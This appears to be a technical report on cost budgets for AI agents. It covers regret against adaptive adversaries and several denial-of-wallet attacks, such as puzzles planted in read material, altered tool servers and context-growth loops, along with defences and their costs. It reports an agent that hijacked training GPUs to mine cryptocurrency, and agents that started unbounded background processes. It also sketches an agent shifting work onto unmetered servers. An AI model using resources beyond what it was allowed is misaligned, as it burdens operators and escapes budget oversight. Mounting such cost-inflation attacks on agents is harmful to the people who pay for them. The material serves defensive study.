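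The most useful addition would be a public log from working services that records each step's cost, the task it belonged to and when the charge became known. The log would have to be long because a rare expensive step can matter more than thousands of ordinary ones. Estimating the frequency of a one-in-a-thousand step to within about 20% takes around 25,000 steps. The log should also include the budget and any limit on answer length, so researchers can calculate how many steps the budget would cover if each cost the maximum possible.

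Someone also needs to check the result of each task. JetBrains already records the time, model, tokens and charge for every call through its gateway, and the study covered 3.1 million calls. Labeling calls with a task number and grading the results, even for a small random sample of tasks, would show how much useful work a dollar buys.

To find out how much steps depend on each other, researchers could randomly choose the model for one early step and record all later costs and the final result. If the choice changes the rest of the project, a rule that prices steps separately will misprice that choice. Detecting a difference of five percentage points in the final success rate would take roughly 1,600 projects for each model.

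## Whether the theory's adversary resembles real attackers

An attacker can also raise an agent's costs deliberately. The worst-case guarantees seem to fit this case because they hold against an adversary that picks the most damaging rewards and costs. This adversary is stronger than most real attackers because it controls every round, while a real attacker may control only a few requests, web pages or tools. But real attackers can also act in ways that the theorems' assumptions rule out.

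### What the theorems allow

In the model of Immorlica and colleagues, the adversary sets each action's reward and its use of each resource for every round before the agent starts. These values are always between 0 and 1. Such an adversary is called oblivious because it can't react to what the agent does.

Braverman and colleagues allow an adaptive adversary, which can know the algorithm and everything the agent has done so far, and can use both to prepare the next table. It must not know the agent's random choice in the current round. If it did, and two models were available, it could make the model the agent is about to call fail and the other succeed in every round. The agent would then solve nothing, even though one of the two models would have solved at least half the tasks.

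A malicious tool server sees each call before it answers, but this gives it no extra power. Planning to waste money on every call has the same effect as writing a high cost for that tool into the table.

Neither kind of adversary may set a cost above the stated maximum, falsify the record of costs and rewards, or use a resource that has no budget. If the ledger in the running example recorded only half of each charge, the strong model would appear to cost 25 cents, so the agent would call it for every task. The agent would spend $5,000 that month, while the ledger would show $2,500 and no overspending.

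For permissions, Parkinson and colleagues similarly assume that the planner and the tool servers may be hostile, but they trust the issuer that keeps the budget, the log and the access controls on each resource.

### When the environment reacts to the agent

Ordinary regret can mislead when the adversary reacts to the agent. It compares the agent's results with those of repeating one action, but it scores the repeated action using the rewards and costs that the adversary chose in response to what the agent actually did. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, point out that this situation could not occur. If the agent had repeated one action, the adversary would have reacted to that and might have chosen different rewards and costs.

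They propose policy regret, which asks what would have happened if the agent had really repeated the action and the adversary had reacted to that. Let ℓₜ(a₁, …, aₜ) be the loss in round t, which may depend on every action so far. The two measures are

Ordinary regret = Σ ℓₜ(a₁, …, aₜ) − min over y of Σ ℓₜ(a₁, …, aₜ₋₁, y)

Policy regret = Σ ℓₜ(a₁, …, aₜ) − min over y of Σ ℓₜ(y, …, y),

averaged over the agent's random choices. Against an advance adversary they are equal, because the loss depends only on the current action.

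Suppose an agent buys data for each of 1,000 tasks from the same seller. The first price is 10 cents. After that, the seller charges 10 cents if the agent haggled over the previous purchase and 50 cents if it didn't. Haggling costs 5 cents in model calls and affects only the next price.

| Strategy | Total cost | Ordinary regret | Policy regret |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always pay at once | $499.60 | $0 | $349.60 |
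| Always haggle | $150.00 | $50.00 | $0 |

At any given price, haggling just adds 5 cents, so an algorithm that minimises ordinary regret learns to pay at once and spends over three times as much as necessary. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) raises the question of whether low policy regret guarantees low ordinary regret. This example shows that it doesn't, because the agent that always haggles has no policy regret but an ordinary regret of 5 cents per task.

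Arora and colleagues prove that no algorithm can guarantee sublinear policy regret if the adversary's memory is unlimited. In their proof, if the agent's first action is a particular one, the adversary sets the highest possible loss in every later round, whatever the agent does. Over T rounds, an agent that starts with that action half the time loses T/2 on average, while a fixed strategy that avoids it would have lost nothing. Yet the agent's ordinary regret is zero, because all actions are equally bad after the first round. A provider that permanently closes an account after one suspicious request behaves much the same way.

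Learning is possible if the adversary remembers only the last m rounds. The agent repeats each choice for τ rounds and learns only from the average result. In the example with the seller, batches of ten tasks would show that haggling costs at most 19 cents per task and paying at once at least 46. If the original algorithm has regret R(J) over J rounds, the policy regret is at most

τ · R(T/τ) + mT/τ + τ.

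The first term of the bound grows with the batch length τ because longer batches give the agent fewer separate choices to learn from. The second term covers the start of each batch, when the adversary is still reacting to choices from the previous one. Suppose the agent has two actions and uses EXP3, a standard bandit algorithm, against an adversary with a memory of one round. Over 10,000 rounds, the best batch length is about ten, and the bound is 20% of the largest possible total loss. Over a million rounds, with the best batch length for that many rounds, the bound falls to about 4%.

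The guarantees of Braverman and colleagues hold against adversaries that react to the agent, but they bound only ordinary regret. Ordinary regret doesn't measure how much the agent would have saved by acting in a way that changed the adversary's reactions.

### Attacks that inflate the bill

Security researchers call an attack that runs up a victim's charges *denial of wallet*. *MCP-38* (2026), a list of threats to agents that connect to outside tools, includes endless tool loops, repeated calls to expensive services and requests for extremely long output. The attacker only has to control something the agent reads or calls, and doesn't need the victim's password.

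In *OverThink*, Kumar, Roh and colleagues (2025) planted puzzles in material such as encyclopedia articles. A reasoning model that read this material worked through the puzzle in its hidden reasoning, then answered the user's question as usual. They tested nine models on questions and later tested coding agents that read planted text in code, documentation or instruction files.

In *Beyond Max Tokens*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) altered tool servers to draw out each exchange over several long calls before returning the correct result. They ran 464 queries on each of six models in a simulated agent system. The table shows the largest increases in tokens per query in the main tests of each attack.

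| Attack | Model or agent | Normal | Under attack | Success rate, normal and under attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Puzzle in a text passage | OpenAI o1 | 160 | 7,440 | 100%, 100% |
| Puzzle in an instruction file | OpenCode with Kimi K2.6 | 722 | 9,175 | 100%, 100% |
| Altered tool server | Mistral Large | 87 | 57,255 | 84%, 78% |

The first two rows count reasoning tokens, and the third counts all output. At $25 per million tokens, the last attack raises the cost of a query from $0.002 to $1.43. The planted instruction file multiplied reasoning tokens by 4.3 in Codex but by 2.8 in Claude Code. Newer models were no more resistant to planted puzzles. Claude 3.7 used about 1,700 reasoning tokens under attack, and Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, used 3,900.

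Another attack exploits the fact that an agent pays to reread its conversation at every call. If a conversation starts with P tokens and each tool result adds g, then N calls read a total of

N·P + g·N(N − 1)/2

tokens. With P and g both at 1,000, ten calls read 55,000 tokens and forty read 820,000. A hostile tool can therefore do a lot of damage by returning long results and keeping the agent busy.

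Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Billable State*, measured this in 243 runs with six model families. Among the sessions with price data, the 69 attacked ones had a median cost of 72 cents and a maximum of $3.40, while none of the nine normal ones cost more than 2.5 cents. They also cite work that found 36 weaknesses of this general kind in 16 of 20 open-source agents.

Unlike these attacks, an injected instruction to buy something may profit the attacker, who could be the seller. The instruction could be in a shop's pages or a tool's output. *Beyond the Protocol* (2025) did not test purchases, but the models it tested carried out other malicious tasks in 52% to 64% of trials with two kinds of hostile tool server and in 81% with hostile outside material. A signed price limit caps the loss on each purchase, but the agent can still buy something the buyer didn't want.

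All these researchers attacked their own test systems, so their figures show how large the damage can be, not how often such attacks happen.

### What the defences interrupt

Content filters miss these attacks because the text contains nothing forbidden. Kumar and colleagues tried three commercial or open-source filters, and none flagged the planted puzzles. When Zhou and colleagues tested safety models that reviewed the whole exchange, the models flagged under 3% of attacks.

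Rewriting the outside material before the agent reads it worked better against the puzzles. On reasoning problems, it cut token use from about six times the normal amount to between 0.5 and 1.5 times. But accuracy fell to 40–50%, compared with 60% without an attack, so the defence caused a loss of accuracy that the attacker had avoided.

Limits on tokens and tool calls cap the cost of an attack but don't stop it. Zhou and colleagues found that the attack adapted to use as much of the allowance as possible. Zhang and colleagues built software that checks the conversation before each new model call, with limits on its size, its growth, the number of tool calls and the money spent. It would have stopped all 41 recorded attacks that they replayed. The check for sudden growth caught most of them early and raised two false alarms in 1,050 normal runs. However, tight limits also stop legitimate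 work. The software's standard limit on consecutive tool calls stopped all 60 legitimate jobs of eight to twelve steps.

They therefore applied that limit only when the conversation was growing abnormally, which removed these interruptions and still stopped every recorded attack. They also tested a spending limit that rises from 10 cents to 13 and then 16 cents as software outside the agent confirms that the job has reached milestones. On 24 jobs, agents succeeded 22 times under this limit, at an average cost of 11.3 cents, and 13 times under a fixed limit of 10 cents, at an average cost of 9.9 cents. The jobs contained no attacks. A hostile tool that lets the agent reach real milestones could probably claim the higher limit too, but no more. The method also needs milestones that software can check, which many tasks lack.

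Removing old tool results from the conversation saves money but can leave the agent without information it needs. Zhang and colleagues ran the same jobs with old results kept in full, summarized or removed. Keeping them in full cost 21% to 36% more than the alternatives. On 12 jobs that depended on earlier results, agents with summaries succeeded 10 or 11 times, depending on the provider, while agents without old results succeeded twice.

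### When the attacker wants the budget to run out

A hard cap limits what the victim can lose, but an attacker may be trying to make the agent reach it. Zhang and colleagues point out that inflated costs then use up the budget before the real work is finished. With the earlier limits of $5 per task and $150 per day, an attacker who submits 30 requests each morning that each use the full $5 stops the agent from working for its users for the rest of the day.

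Regret doesn't measure this harm. Suppose 10,000 hostile requests arrive among the 10,000 real tasks and the agent can't tell them apart. On a hostile request, a cheap call costs 40 cents and a strong one $2, and neither earns anything. The best fixed distribution now calls the cheap model on 60% of all requests and skips the rest. It solves 3,000 tasks, compared with 7,000 before the attack. An agent that also solves 3,000 has zero regret, even though the attack left 4,000 more tasks unsolved.

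The competitive ratio holds only if the operator has allowed for the extra requests and their higher cost. With 20,000 requests costing up to $2 each, the guaranteed fraction ρ falls from 60% to 7.5%, or 225 tasks before subtracting the term of order √T.

The maximum must also apply to the whole round. If a round is a task, the operator needs a cap on the whole task, because an altered tool server can keep every model call within its limit and still multiply the number of calls. Guarantees for stable conditions don't hold against an attacker, who has no reason to draw requests from a fixed distribution.

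### Agents that move to unmetered resources

The agent may undermine the accounting even without an outside attacker. A price rule compares reward with metered cost, so under the rule any unmetered resource is free. Suppose the agent can also solve 90% of tasks by running a long search on the company's own servers. The search costs 5 cents in model calls and $3 in processor time, but the budget covers only model calls. At a price of one solved task per dollar, the search appears to be worth 0.9 − 0.05 = 0.85, compared with 0.4 for a call to either model. The agent therefore runs the search for every task and uses $30,000 of processor time while staying well within its $3,000 budget.

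With all costs included, the search would be worth 0.9 − 3.05 = −2.15, so skipping the task would be better. A tighter budget makes the problem worse because it raises the price, which makes metered calls look less attractive. The agent can cause this just by following its rule, without intending any deception.

The best-known case of an agent using computing power outside its task involves ROME, an agent model that a team linked to Alibaba describes in *Let It Flow* (2025). ROME diverted processors from its own training to mine cryptocurrency. The Block's *Alibaba-linked AI agent hijacked GPUs for unauthorized crypto mining, researchers say* reports that this raised operating costs and that the researchers explained the behavior as a side effect of reinforcement learning. According to Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026), nobody had instructed the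 agent to mine, and the researchers responded with tighter restrictions. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes a less dramatic case, in which agents responded to harmless requests by starting background programs with no stopping condition.

These cases show that agents can use computing power nobody meant them to use, but not that a budget on one resource pushed them towards another. To test that, researchers could limit an agent's model calls, leave its processor time unlimited, and measure whether processor use rises as the limit on calls tightens.

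### Separate budgets for each source

An operator can contain an attack by giving each source of requests its own budget. For example, if ten customers each have $300 instead of sharing $3,000, one customer can't use up the other nine's money.

Separate budgets waste money when demand is uneven. Suppose five customers bring 100 tasks each and the other five bring 1,900 each. A small customer can use the strong model for every task for $50, so $250 of its $300 budget goes unspent, while the large customers have to use the cheap model for most of their tasks. The operator can reduce the waste by reserving $200 for each customer, putting the remaining $1,000 in a common pool, and letting each customer take up to $200 from the pool.

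| Arrangement | Most that one customer can use up | Tasks solved, equal demand | Tasks solved, uneven demand |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One shared budget | $3,000 | 7,000 | 7,000 |
| $300 each | $300 | 7,000 | 5,750 |
| $200 each plus a shared pool | $400 | 7,000 | 6,250 |

Small budgets also make learning harder, as the second section showed. The agent can reduce this problem by sharing what it learns about the models across customers, but it still has to set a separate price for each budget.

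Zhang and colleagues suggest setting limits in layers, from the whole account down to the single task, and always applying the tightest one. A user can lower the limit on a task but can't raise a limit set above it. An attacker who can open many accounts gets a new budget with each one, so new accounts also need a combined limit.

Per-customer budgets don't help when the attack comes through a web page or tool that many customers' agents use, so the operator also needs a budget for each tool. Zhang and colleagues also tested attacks that pass the agent from one tool to another so that no single tool's usage looks high, and only a limit on the whole task catches those.
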